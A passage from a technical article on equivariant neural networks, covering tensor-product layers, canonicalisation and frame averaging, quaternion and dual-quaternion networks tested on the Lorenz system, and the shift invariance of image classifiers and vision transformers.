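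Weighted sums and rescaling can only turn two vectors into other vectors in the same plane. A magnetic field pushes a moving charge at right angles to both the field and the charge's velocity, so a network given only these two vectors would need another operation to predict the force.

Tensor-product layers supply one. For two vectors v and w, the nine products of a coordinate of v with a coordinate of w form a 3-by-3 table. A rotation changes this table, but the table splits into parts that never mix with one another:

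- One number, the dot product, which does not change.
- Three numbers, the cross product, which rotate as a vector.
- Five numbers, the part of the table that is symmetric about its diagonal and whose diagonal adds up to zero.

For v = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0), the dot product is 0 and the cross product is (0, 0, 1), which points out of the plane of v and w.

Features that transform like these parts have degree 0, 1 and 2, and a feature of degree l consists of 2l + 1 numbers. Multiplying features of degrees l1 and l2 gives parts of every degree from |l1 − l2| to l1 + l2. The constants that separate the product into these parts, called Clebsch-Gordan coefficients, are derived mathematically rather than learned.

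For each atom in a molecule, a typical layer of this kind multiplies each neighbour's features by a learned function of the distance and by the spherical harmonics of the direction, which are standard functions with 2l + 1 values for each degree l. It then splits the products into parts that each have a single degree and sums them over the neighbours. Further weights can mix features of the same degree, but all 2l + 1 numbers in a feature must share the same weight. The layer ends with gated activations.

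These networks are exact for SO(3), but Lippmann and Hamprecht report that the naive calculation takes compute proportional to L⁶, where L is the highest degree. A later method uses an equivalent calculation based on SO(2) and reduces this to L³, so doubling L multiplies the compute by 8 instead of 64.

Geometric-algebra transformers can represent translations in their features. In a transformer, every element of the input exchanges information with every other through weighted averages, and the network computes the weights from the elements. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose features are lists of 16 numbers called multivectors. A multivector can represent a point, a direction, a translation or a rotation. The network is equivariant under E(3), which consists of all rigid motions and reflections.

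Brehmer and colleagues also estimate that training an ordinary transformer takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each element of the data. A network made only of multivectors would take about 171, because each weight takes part in many more multiplications, and their mixture of multivectors and ordinary numbers takes about 61. Two of their networks with the same operation count could still differ in training time by up to a factor of ten.

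### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation shifts and rotates each input to a standard position and orientation, without changing the network. For the thrown ball, we can put the origin at the latest position and turn the axes about the vertical until the ball's last horizontal movement points along x. From either camera, the earlier position is then (−1, 0, −0.8) and the latest is (0, 0, 0). The network receives the same numbers in both cases and, if it has learned the task, forecasts (1, 0, 0.4). Undoing the shift and rotation gives (2, 4, 2.7) for the door camera and (6, 2, 2.7) for the window camera, both correct.

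*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) states the general formula. If c(x) is the transformation that takes the standard pose to the input x, the complete network is

F(x) = c(x) f(c(x)⁻¹x).

It is equivariant if c(gx) = g c(x), because then

F(gx) = g c(x) f(c(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx) = g F(x).

The inner network f can be any network, and it runs only once. The same method works for any group for which we can find a suitable c.

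No such c exists for a symmetric input. If the ball goes straight up, its horizontal movement is zero, so there is no direction to align with the x-axis. More generally, if some rotation g leaves the input x unchanged, then c(gx) = c(x). Equivariance also requires c(gx) = g c(x), and both equations can hold only if g is the rotation by zero degrees. A practical system picks one of the equally good poses, so any sideways motion the network forecasts for the ball would point in an arbitrary direction.

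One can also train a second network to choose the pose. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) does this for images by passing every transformed copy of the picture through an ordinary network and scoring each result against a learned reference vector. If the transformations are quarter-turns, turning the picture only reorders the four scores, so the method picks the same copy each time. *Eq.Bot* (2026) uses learned canonicalisation for robots. It turns the image of the whole scene into the chosen orientation, runs the robot's control network once, and turns the predicted movement back. The paper focuses on quarter-turns.

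A single pose for the whole input has a drawback in large structures, because the network receives different numbers for identical clusters of atoms that are oriented differently within a molecule. Local canonicalisation gives each atom its own axes, based on its neighbours, so that identical clusters produce the same numbers. But the same numbers describe different vectors in different atoms' axes, and Lippmann and Hamprecht note that many such networks pass vectors between atoms without converting them. Recent versions convert them exactly.

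### Frame averaging and unavoidable jumps

Canonicalisation can turn a tiny change in the original data into a large change in the network's input. Suppose a second ball is 3 metres from the first along x, and we still align the axes with the first ball's horizontal movement. If the first ball goes almost straight up and drifts by 1 millimetre along x, the second ball is at 3 in the standard frame. If the first ball drifts by 1 millimetre the other way, the axes turn by 180 degrees and the second ball is at −3, so a 2-millimetre change in the drift has moved the network's input by 6 metres.

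A different rule for choosing the axes would only move the jump to other inputs. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of n points in d dimensions when n ≥ d ≥ 2. For translations, one does exist, such as subtracting the first point from every point.

The proof uses topology, outlined here for two points in the plane. Pairs of points whose squared distances from the origin add up to 1 form a three-dimensional sphere, and their orbits under rotation form an ordinary two-dimensional sphere. A continuous canonicalisation would choose one pair from each orbit and so place a copy of the two-dimensional sphere inside the three-dimensional one. There, the copy can shrink continuously to a point. Mapping each pair back to its orbit would then shrink the two-dimensional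 sphere to a point within itself, which is impossible.

The theorem means that, for every canonicalisation, some continuous network f becomes discontinuous when we wrap it in that canonicalisation. A trained network's output may still change little at the jump, for example if the network has learned to be nearly invariant. But Dym and colleagues found discontinuities in a trained canonicalisation system for point clouds. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that local axes are usually robust to random disturbances, especially if the training data contain noise.

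Puny and colleagues average over several poses instead of choosing one. In principle, averaging g f(g⁻¹x) over every g in a group makes any network f equivariant, but there are infinitely many rotations. They prove that averaging over a small set of transformations F(x), called a frame, is enough if the set moves with the input, meaning F(gx) = g F(x).

For point clouds, frame averaging uses the points' average position and their principal axes, the perpendicular directions ordered from widest to narrowest spread. Either end of each axis can be positive, so there are eight possible sets of axes in space. Four are rotations, and the other four include a reflection. To be equivariant under SE(3), the network runs once for each of the four rotations, converts the outputs back to the original coordinates and averages them. The equivariance is exact unless the points have equal spread along two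 axes, which leaves those axes undefined. Near such a shape, a tiny change in the points can turn the axes by a large angle, so the averaged output can jump.

Dym and colleagues prove that, for two or more points in the plane, no frame of limited size avoids this problem if all its members have equal weight. A frame with unequal weights can avoid it, at least for invariant outputs. In the plane, such a frame can have one rotation for each point, which turns the cloud until that point lies on the positive x-axis. The rotation's weight falls to zero as the point approaches the centre, where its direction becomes unreliable. In three dimensions, their construction needs up to n(n − 1) rotations for n points, or 9,900 for 100 points, compared with four for the principal axes.

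To reduce the number of runs, one can run the network on a random sample of the transformations. Dym and colleagues tested this for another symmetry, in which the points of a handwritten digit arrive in random order. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous canonicalisation, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy. Their two weighted frames gave about 75 per cent with one sample, and 88.4 and 88.7 per cent with 25. Continuity thus improved accuracy by about 3 points, but the network had to run 25 times for each digit.

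*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) makes the choice of pose depend on the network that performs the task. For example, we can take the highest "ball" score that a classifier gives to any rotated copy of the input. The best rotation can jump as the input changes, but the old and new rotations have equal scores at the jump, so the highest score changes continuously. The theorem of Dym and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns poses that depend on the input alone. However, each input requires a search for the best rotation.

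## Do complex, quaternion and dual quaternion networks carry over to a new frame?

The designs in the previous section restrict a layer's weights so that the layer commutes with rotation. Hypercomplex-valued networks instead use complex numbers, quaternions or dual quaternions in place of ordinary numbers, including for the weights. Multiplication in these number systems can describe rotations and, with dual quaternions, translations as well. A complex-valued network carries over to rotated frames in the plane if its activations and biases are suitable. Using quaternions or dual quaternions does not guarantee that a network carries over to new frames in space, although some researchers have concluded that hypercomplex-valued networks do so automatically.

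### Three number systems

A complex number x + iy, with i² = −1, represents the point (x, y). Multiplying it by cos θ + i sin θ rotates the point by θ, as in Harmonic Networks. For example, i(3 + 4i) = −4 + 3i, so multiplying by i rotates the point (3, 4) by 90° to (−4, 3).

A quaternion has four components, s + xi + yj + zk. Each of the units i, j and k has the square −1, and ij = k, jk = i and ki = j. The order matters, since ji = −k. A position (x, y, z) becomes the quaternion p = xi + yj + zk, with s = 0. To rotate it by θ about an axis through the origin, we multiply on both sides:

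p → r p r*, with r = cos(θ/2) + u sin(θ/2),

where u is the unit vector along the axis and r* is r with the signs of its i, j and k components reversed. A single product is not enough. Multiplying by k on the left turns i into j and j into −i, which is a quarter-turn about the vertical, but it also turns k into −1, which is not a position at all.

A dual number has the form a + εb, where ε² = 0, so

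(a + εb)(c + εd) = ac + ε(ad + bc).

In a dual quaternion, a and b are quaternions, which makes eight numbers in total. We can call a the non-dual part and b the dual part. If we write a position as 1 + εp and a shift by t as 1 + εt/2, then multiplying on both sides moves the position:

(1 + εt/2)(1 + εp)(1 + εt/2) = 1 + ε(p + t).

Only some dual quaternions represent rigid motions. According to *Using Lie derivatives with dual quaternions for parallel robots* (2022), the non-dual part must have length 1, and the dual part must be perpendicular to it.

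A layer in these networks multiplies each input by a weight from the same number system and adds the products. Multiplying a quaternion input by a fixed quaternion weight is the same as multiplying its four components by a 4-by-4 matrix. *Asymptotically Stable Quaternion-valued Hopfield-structured Neural Network with Periodic Projection-based Supervised Learning Rules* (2025) notes that a weight on the left of the input gives a different matrix from the same weight on the right. In either case, the weight's four numbers fill all 16 matrix entries, so a quaternion layer has a quarter of the free weights of an ordinary layer of the same size, and a dual quaternion layer has an eighth.

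### Learning one transformation

Matsui, Isokawa and colleagues (2004) reported that quaternion networks learned correct geometrical transformations in 3D space, while real-valued networks failed. Yamauchi, Nitta and Ohnishi (2024) write in *Learning Characteristics of Reverse Quaternion Neural Network* that the tasks were scaling, shifting and rotating objects, and that the quaternion network performed all three perfectly.

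Shared weights can help with such tasks. Suppose a layer must learn to double vectors in space, and every training vector lies along x. A single quaternion weight w must then satisfy wi = 2i, so w = 2, and the layer doubles vectors in every direction. An ordinary 3-by-3 matrix would need training vectors in three independent directions to learn this.

But a network can learn one transformation without being equivariant. Suppose the task is to turn every object a quarter-turn about the vertical. If we tip the frame onto its side, the vertical lies along a different axis, but the learned function still turns objects about the old one. Adding a fixed shift does not commute with rotation, and scaling about the origin does not commute with translation, so none of the three target functions is equivariant under SE(3). Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, point out that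 an equivariant network cannot learn a function that lacks the symmetry. If the quaternion networks of Matsui and colleagues succeeded at all three tasks, they could represent functions that are not equivariant.

Yamauchi and colleagues trained small quaternion networks to turn points on one line into points on a perpendicular line, then tested them on a direction missing from training, a third line perpendicular to both. The simplest rotation that fits the training data is a quarter-turn about the third line, which would leave that line in place. Instead, the networks moved it to within 5 degrees, on average, of perpendicular to its original direction.

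They compared networks that multiply by the weight on the left with networks that multiply on the right. Over 50 trials, the angle between the two outputs averaged 87.65 degrees and ranged from 15 to 159. The researchers interpret this average as a sign that both had learned 90-degree rotations. However, two unrelated directions would also differ by 90 degrees on average, and the training data do not determine where the third line should go.

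### The Lorenz experiment

The Lorenz experiment of Vieira and colleagues, from the first section, is a direct test of whether these number systems help in a new frame. The path follows the equations

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Each network trained on 1,000 of the 10,000 positions to predict the next position from the previous two. All three had one hidden layer with ReLU and about 1,280 parameters, which allowed 128 ordinary hidden units, 80 quaternion units or 53 dual quaternion units. Training lasted 250 passes with the whole training set in one batch, so each network's weights changed only 250 times. The table gives the mean squared errors on the four test sets, followed by the error ratio for both motions together.

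| Network | Original | Translated | Rotated | Both | Ratio (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | 0.433 | 4.648 | 118.719 | 192.766 | 445 |
| Quaternion | 0.756 | 7.952 | 178.102 | 263.051 | 348 |
| Dual quaternion | 0.272 | 0.183 | 2.140 | 3.617 | 13 |

The typical error, measured as a distance, grew by factors of about 21, 19 and 3.6. The quaternion network did worse than the real-valued one on all four test sets, and its error grew by a smaller factor only because it was higher to begin with. The dual quaternion network did best on every set, by a factor of more than 50 on the data with both motions. The paper tested only one translation and one rotation, and it doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs.

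Vieira and colleagues conclude that equivariance is a natural consequence of using dual quaternions, and that the network learned the rigid motions of the Lorenz system "rather than mimicking a local behavior".

A dual quaternion network was also used to forecast human poses from the 3D positions of 13 joints and the body's centre of mass. Its average joint error was 15.23 centimetres, compared with 16.35 for a quaternion version and 16.76 for the real-valued network, and it had 88 per cent fewer parameters than the real-valued one. The reported scores do not include a test on shifted or rotated inputs, so they are not evidence about new frames.

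### Does the algebra make the network equivariant?

The trained dual quaternion network is not exactly equivariant. By the flat-error identity, an exactly equivariant network has an error ratio of 1 for every rigid motion. This network had ratios of 0.67 for the translation, 7.9 for the rotation and 13 for both together.

Although the error was lower on the translated data, the network did worse on another measure in the paper, prediction gain, which fell from 63.6 to 52.7. The paper defines prediction gain as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the signal's variance divided by the error's variance. A translation does not change the signal's variance, so by this formula the error's variance must have grown about twelvefold. Both measurements can be right if most of the original error was a constant offset, which does not affect variance, and the translation made that offset smaller.

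The algebra explains why the ratios can differ from 1. In the plane, a rotation is itself a complex number, and complex numbers can be multiplied in any order. If w is a complex weight and r a rotation, then

w(rp) = r(wp).

As a matrix, the complex weight w = a + ib is aI + bJ, the form needed in the doubling example. Every complex weight therefore commutes with every rotation in the plane.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input p on the left by a quaternion weight w. Rotating the input by a unit quaternion r gives w r p r*, whereas rotating the output gives r w p r*. These are equal for every rotation only if wr = rw for every r, which is true only when w is a real number. For example, if w = k and p = i, the output is ki = j. A quarter-turn about the x-axis leaves the input i unchanged, so the layer still gives j, but the same turn should change the output to k.

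The reason is easier to see if we split the weight into a real number a and a vector v. The vector part of the product wp is

ap + v × p,

where × is the cross product. Training sets v to some fixed direction in the training frame. When the data rotate, v does not rotate with them. A weight on the right has the same problem, with the sign of the cross product reversed.

The activations and biases can also stop these networks from carrying over to a new frame. *Ghost Features and Spooky Transfer Learning for Hypercomplex-Valued Neural Networks* (2026) notes that hypercomplex networks commonly use split ReLU, which replaces each negative component with zero. Split ReLU does not commute with rotation, for the reasons in the previous section, so even a complex-valued network that used it would not carry over to a rotated frame. The Lorenz networks must also have had biases, because their parameter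 counts only reach about 1,280 if biases are included. The quaternion network has 160 weights into its hidden layer, 80 weights out of it and 80 biases, and each consists of four numbers.

*Universal Approximation Theorem for Vector- and Hypercomplex-Valued Neural Networks* (Valle, Vital and Vieira, 2024) proves that quaternion networks with split ReLU and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Most of these functions are not equivariant, and a network design that is equivariant whatever its weights could not approximate them. Quaternion multiplication therefore cannot guarantee equivariance by itself.

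Vieira and colleagues base their claim on the fact that a dual quaternion can describe a rigid motion as a turn about an axis combined with a slide along it. They argue that this description does not depend on the coordinate system. The axis is the same line in the room in every frame, but the eight numbers that describe the motion change with the frame. If g is the change of frame, a motion m becomes g m g⁻¹. A trained weight keeps its old numbers, so in the new frame it describes a motion about a different line in the room. The network's input contains two positions, which generally do not satisfy the length and perpendicularity conditions a dual quaternion must meet to describe a rigid motion.

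*Quaternion Approximate Networks for Enhanced Image Classification and Oriented Object Detection* (2025) makes a similar claim for images, reporting that its layers capture "rotation-aware features". In these layers, the four quaternion components are channels, which are values stored at each place in the picture. Rotating the picture moves these values to other places but does not multiply them by a quaternion. The algebra therefore does not guarantee that the network will work on rotated pictures, although it may still learn to handle them.

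### The latest position drops out of the forecast

The product rule has another consequence for the Lorenz network. Its input is one dual quaternion, with the older position p1 in the non-dual part and the latest position p2 in the dual part. Multiplying by a weight a + εb gives

(a + εb)(p1 + εp2) = ap1 + ε(ap2 + bp1).

The non-dual part does not contain p2. Adding a bias does not change this, and neither does split ReLU, because it acts on each component separately. The output layer follows the same product rule. The network's forecast is the non-dual part of its output, so it depends only on p1, the older of the two positions.

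This follows from the published formulas, if ReLU acts on each component. The program used may differ from them, and an activation that mixes the real and dual parts would let p2 affect the forecast. If the program matches the formulas, an ordinary quaternion network with 53 hidden units and a single input position computes the forecast. The other half of the parameters can affect the forecast only during training, because the training target also requires the dual part of the output to be zero.

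Valle and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Lorenz experiment, describe the same limitation for dual numbers. They trained a network on inputs a + εb, with a and b between −1 and 1, to produce an output whose non-dual part was a² − b². The mean squared error stopped falling at 0.0421.

The product rule predicts almost the same value. If the non-dual output cannot depend on b, the error is lowest when b² is replaced with its average, 1/3. This leaves a mean squared error of 4/45 in that component, or about 0.044 when averaged with an error of zero in the other. The researchers then rewrote the dual numbers as combinations of 1 + ε and 1 − ε, which lets both outputs depend on both inputs, and the error continued to fall.

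Without the latest position, a network can still in principle forecast the Lorenz system two steps ahead from p1 on the original data, because the equations determine the particle's whole future from its position at any one moment. But that forecast can't be exactly equivariant under SE(3) unless it is p1 itself. Rotating about p1 leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant forecast must also stay unchanged under every such rotation, and p1 is the only point that meets this condition.

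The dual quaternion network may have low ratios because it learned to return something close to p1, which would give small errors on the moved data as long as the particle moved little between steps. Comparing the network's forecasts with its inputs would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

### What two positions allow

If both positions do reach the forecast, an equivariant forecast must lie on the line through them, as the example of the thrown ball showed. Xie and Smidt give the general rule that the output of an equivariant function must have at least the symmetry of its input.

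We can write down every such forecast. By the result of Villar and colleagues on weighted sums, it has the form

p2 + c(d)(p2 − p1),

where d is the distance between the two positions and c is any function of that distance. Their result includes reflections, and they note that functions equivariant under rotations alone can also contain cross products. But a cross product needs two independent vectors, and two positions give only one difference. Setting c = 0 gives persistence, and c = 1 continues in a straight line at the same speed.

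The Lorenz path bends, so none of these forecasts can follow it exactly. An equivariant network given three positions would have two difference vectors, so its forecast could bend too.

The straight-line forecast can still be accurate if the steps are short. Suppose the particle is at (1, 1, 1) and successive positions are 0.01 time units apart. The equations give a velocity of (0, 26, −1.67), so persistence misses the next position by about 0.26. Straight-line continuation misses by about 0.026, and almost all of that error is sideways, which no choice of c can remove.

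Neither forecast requires any training, and both have an error ratio of exactly 1. They also show why success on moved data is weak evidence that a network has learned the Lorenz system. The equations treat x, y and z differently, and a shifted or rotated path generally does not satisfy them. For example, if the whole path is shifted by 10 along x, the particle is at (11, 1, 1) and still moves by about 0.26 in the next step. But the Lorenz equations applied at its new coordinates give a velocity of (−100, 296, 8.33), and the resulting forecast misses by about 2.7. A network that applied the equations perfectly to the latest position would do about ten times worse here than persistence.

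If the dual quaternion network does well on moved data, that is evidence against its having learned the system's equations. A local rule, such as staying near the last position or continuing in the same direction, would explain the result better. The paper does not report a persistence baseline, which repeats the last position, for the Lorenz data, and it does not give the time between positions needed to calculate that baseline's error. The pose experiment does include this baseline, under the name "zero velocity". Its error was 29.35 centimetres, almost twice that of the dual quaternion network, so the network had clearly learned more than persistence in that experiment.

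An experiment can test learned equations in a new frame if the network also receives the directions on which the equations depend. *Lie Neurons* (2023) runs such a test on a spinning rigid body, whose motion depends on how its mass is distributed. It applies ten random rotations to the test trajectories and also rotates an input that describes the system. A correct forecast then rotates with the inputs, so an equivariant network can learn the real dynamics.

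### Redesigned quaternion and complex networks

Shen and colleagues make quaternion networks exactly equivariant under rotation by using real numbers as weights, along with the changes to biases and activations described in the previous section. A real weight w commutes with every quaternion, so w r p r* = r(wp)r*. To classify an object, before the last few layers the network converts each quaternion feature to its squared length, which rotation does not change.

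With real weights, the layers multiply all three coordinates of a feature by the same number, as Vector Neurons does with ordinary vectors, instead of multiplying quaternions by quaternions. The equivariance comes from the restrictions on the layers, not from the quaternions, which are a convenient way to write the rotations.

Shen and colleagues tested a converted version of DGCNN, an existing point-cloud network, on the 40 object categories of ModelNet40. After training without rotations, the original network was 92.90 per cent accurate on unrotated objects and 29.74 per cent on randomly rotated ones. The converted network was 83.03 per cent accurate on both. It had the same number of parameters as the original but needed 8.24 billion operations instead of 3.53 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion reduces what a network can represent, which is consistent with the loss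 of almost 10 points on unrotated objects.

In the plane, complex weights need no such restriction. Honor and colleagues use them to control a simulated swarm of robots with no shared compass. Each robot measures velocities and relative positions along its own axes. It multiplies each message from a neighbour by a complex number that represents the angle between the two robots' axes, which converts the message to its own frame. The complex weights and length-based activations then preserve the equivariance exactly. Translations do not affect the network, because its inputs contain only differences between velocities and between positions.

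The researchers trained complex-valued networks of nine sizes to imitate a controller that aligns the robots' velocities. The controller uses information from the whole swarm, but each network had information only from nearby robots. For comparison, the researchers trained real-valued networks of the same sizes on randomly turned frames, with the angles between frames as extra inputs. All nine complex-valued networks closely matched the controller, including one with only two layers of eight units. None of the real-valued networks did, and the larger ones performed worse than the smaller ones.

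The complex-valued networks also stayed close to the controller when runs lasted 5 seconds instead of the 2 seconds used in training. They did less well when the researchers cut the robots' communication range by 20 per cent, a change that rotating the frames cannot produce. The variation in the robots' velocities then stayed within a factor of ten of the controller's, compared with almost a factor of 100 for the real-valued network. Both types of network also relied on nonlinear functions of distance that the researchers had calculated in advance, because the layers add up the neighbours' data before applying an activation.

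## Are image classifiers unaffected when the picture shifts?

Shifting a picture by a single pixel changes the numbers inside most image classifiers, though it rarely changes a good classifier's label. A convolution's output shifts with the picture, so researchers long expected convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima made that argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, an early image network. After the convolutions, many networks apply global average pooling, which averages each feature across the picture. An average doesn't depend on position, so the answer should stay the same.

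*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that this reasoning is correct for a network that keeps a value for every pixel in every layer. Almost no practical network does this, and the guarantee also fails at the edges of the picture and in some networks' final layers.

### Downsampling

Downsampling reduces the number of places at which a network stores values. This saves computation and lets later layers combine information from a larger part of the picture. Max-pooling, for example, can divide a row of values into pairs and keep the larger of each pair. Suppose a feature detector outputs 1 at two neighbouring pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the picture moves right one pixel at a time.

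| Detector's output | Max-pooling | Sum | Max-pooling with blur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 | ¼ 1 ¼ 0 | 1½ |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 | 0 ¾ ¾ 0 | 1½ |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 ¼ 1 ¼ | 1½ |

With plain max-pooling, a one-pixel shift doubles the sum and therefore the average that reaches the final layer. A two-pixel shift restores both, because the pairs line up with the pattern again. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, found the same periodic effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, whether that was 2, 3 or 4 pixels.

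This effect is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, we can keep every second value of a row without losing information only if the row contains no ripples shorter than four pixels. A detector that responds at only one or two pixels produces much shorter ripples. Deep networks downsample several times, and the factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a total factor of 60 for one network, InceptionResNetV2, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

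Azulay and Weiss also measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the label, using six trained networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label for up to about 30 per cent of pictures. When they moved a crop by one pixel within an ordinary photograph, the label changed for only 6 to 7 per cent of pictures in three of the networks. The networks had not trained on shrunken pictures with black surroundings, so the higher figure partly reflects unfamiliar inputs. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on shifted crops makes a network's labels resistant to shifts only in pictures very similar to its training data.

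### Anti-aliasing repairs

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) reviews the fixes that followed. In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and then keeping every second value. The right-hand columns of the table show this method with blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the sum no longer changes.

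The individual values still change, and a later activation can make their sums differ. If the next layer subtracts 0.8 from each value and applies ReLU, the first row adds up to 0.2 and the second to 0. Too much blur also removes details that the classifier needs.

Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the values at even positions with those at odd positions and keeps whichever set is larger overall. A one-pixel shift swaps the two sets, so the method still keeps the same values. This is exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge, but not for half-pixel shifts.

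In 2023, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry built an alias-free convolutional network that also handles fractional shifts. It raises the resolution before each activation, then filters out the finest detail and lowers the resolution again. Singh and colleagues use a form of canonicalisation inside each downsampling layer by measuring positions from the feature map's largest value. On three datasets of small pictures, their networks gave the same label after every cyclic shift tested.

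### Padding and final layers

A convolution at the edge of a picture needs values from beyond the edge, and networks usually fill these in with zeros. Suppose six pixels in a row all have brightness 1, and a layer adds each pixel to its two neighbours. The output is (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2), because each end pixel has a zero on one side. A second such layer gives (5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5). The pixels are identical, but the outputs now depend on each pixel's distance from the edge, and each additional layer spreads this effect one pixel inward. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, notes that Kayhan and van Gemert observed convolutional networks learning features that depend on absolute position.

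Wang, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks*, prove that a layer of weighted sums and biases is exactly equivariant under cyclic shifts only if its filters wrap around from each edge to the opposite one and its bias is the same everywhere. Their exactly equivariant networks also don't downsample.

Some classifiers have a further problem in their final layers. VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, passes its last grid of features to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each feature at each place, so the layer multiplies a feature by a different weight when it moves. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared a network of this kind with one that used global average pooling, on 160 ImageNet categories and shifts of up to 50 pixels. Relative to centred pictures, the dense version lost 9 percentage points of accuracy on average and the pooled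 version lost 6. The pooled version was also slightly more accurate overall, although it had about 82,000 trainable weights and the dense version had 5.2 million.

The losses can be much larger in small networks. Wang, Yu and Gao trained LeNet-5, which also ends in dense layers, on centred handwritten digits. Random cyclic shifts of up to 8 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, reduced its accuracy from 98.9 to 35.7 per cent. They then put an exactly equivariant network in front of it to estimate and undo the shift, which kept accuracy at 98.6 per cent for every range of shifts they tested.

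### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is equivalent to a convolution that keeps only every sixteenth position. After a one-pixel shift, every patch has lost a line of pixels on one side and gained one on the other. The patches contain the same pixels as before only after a shift of 16 pixels. Even then the output can change, because the network usually adds a position code to each patch's numbers, and this code depends on the patch's place in the grid.

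Position codes remain detectable in the features of large image models. *AutoRASOR* (2026) examines DINOv3, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, using electron microscope images whose texture is similar throughout. DINOv3's features still varied with position, most strongly in its later layers. *INSID3* (2026) reports that removing the position-dependent part of the features improved the matching of corresponding points in different pictures by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points.

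A layer trained on top of such features can learn to ignore position. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a layer that labels each pixel using features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 0.762 on the original pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. According to the paper, trouble is more likely in fields like materials science, where there may be too little data to train such a layer.

Michaeli and Soudry also built an alias-free transformer. They started from XCiT, which computes its attention weights from sums over all positions, so a cyclic shift doesn't change them. They removed the position codes and filtered out fine detail before each downsampling step and after each activation. After random whole-pixel cyclic shifts, the small version kept the same label for 99.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 83.7 per cent for the original XCiT. After half-pixel shifts, the small version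 kept the same label for 98.7 per cent, the original for 82.0 per cent, and a version with adaptive polyphase sampling for 87.5 per cent. Accuracy on unshifted pictures stayed at about 70 per cent. The main drawback was training time, which rose from 69 to 487 hours for a larger version.

### Large shifts, with and without augmentation

Gunasekar tested whether training data can provide what these designs build in. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures in ten categories. Gunasekar centred each 32-pixel-wide picture on a plain canvas 48 pixels wide for training, then moved it by up to 8 pixels in each direction for testing, so no part of it was cut off.

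Without augmentation, the convolutional network ResNet-18 was 90.9 per cent accurate at the centre and 81.8 per cent accurate at the worst position. A version with a different normalisation step fell only from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent. Zhang's blurring also helped, but did not make the network fully invariant. For a transformer and a network built from dense layers, the largest drop in accuracy could reach 30 to 50 per cent.

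Gunasekar then trained the networks on pictures that had been randomly mirrored and shifted by up to 4 pixels. The second ResNet-18 now scored 96.0 per cent on centred pictures and 95.6 at the worst position, even though the test shifts were up to twice as large as those in training. With stronger augmentation, which also distorted, partly erased and blended pictures, the transformer was almost as accurate as the convolutional networks on centred pictures and similarly robust to shifts. When Gunasekar removed the shifts from this stronger augmentation, the transformer and the dense network still became more accurate on centred pictures, but not much more robust to shifts.

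These are average accuracies, which can stay the same while many individual labels change, as long as the network loses and gains correct answers at the same rate.

### One-pixel shifts of a real camera

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, studied individual pictures under shifts that, unlike cyclic shifts, a camera could produce. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. To imitate this, they resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 crop, and then moved the crop by one pixel. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object remains inside every possible crop. Proofs about cyclic shifts do not apply here because each of the two crops contains pixels that the other lacks.

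They used two measures of robustness. Consistency is the probability that the output stays the same after a random shift. Adversarial robustness is the share of pictures for which no allowed shift changes the output, so it is the stricter of the two.

They applied both measures to the label and to the representation, a list of several hundred or more numbers that the network computes before choosing a label. Other programs can use the representation to search for similar pictures. To decide whether the representation had changed appreciably, they found the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category and checked whether the shift led to a different match.

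The table shows the percentage of pictures for which a one-pixel shift changed the network's output. OpenCLIP is a transformer trained on two billion captioned pictures, and the alias-free network is the convolutional one from 2023.

| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Match, random shift | Match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
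| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Alias-free network | 74.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

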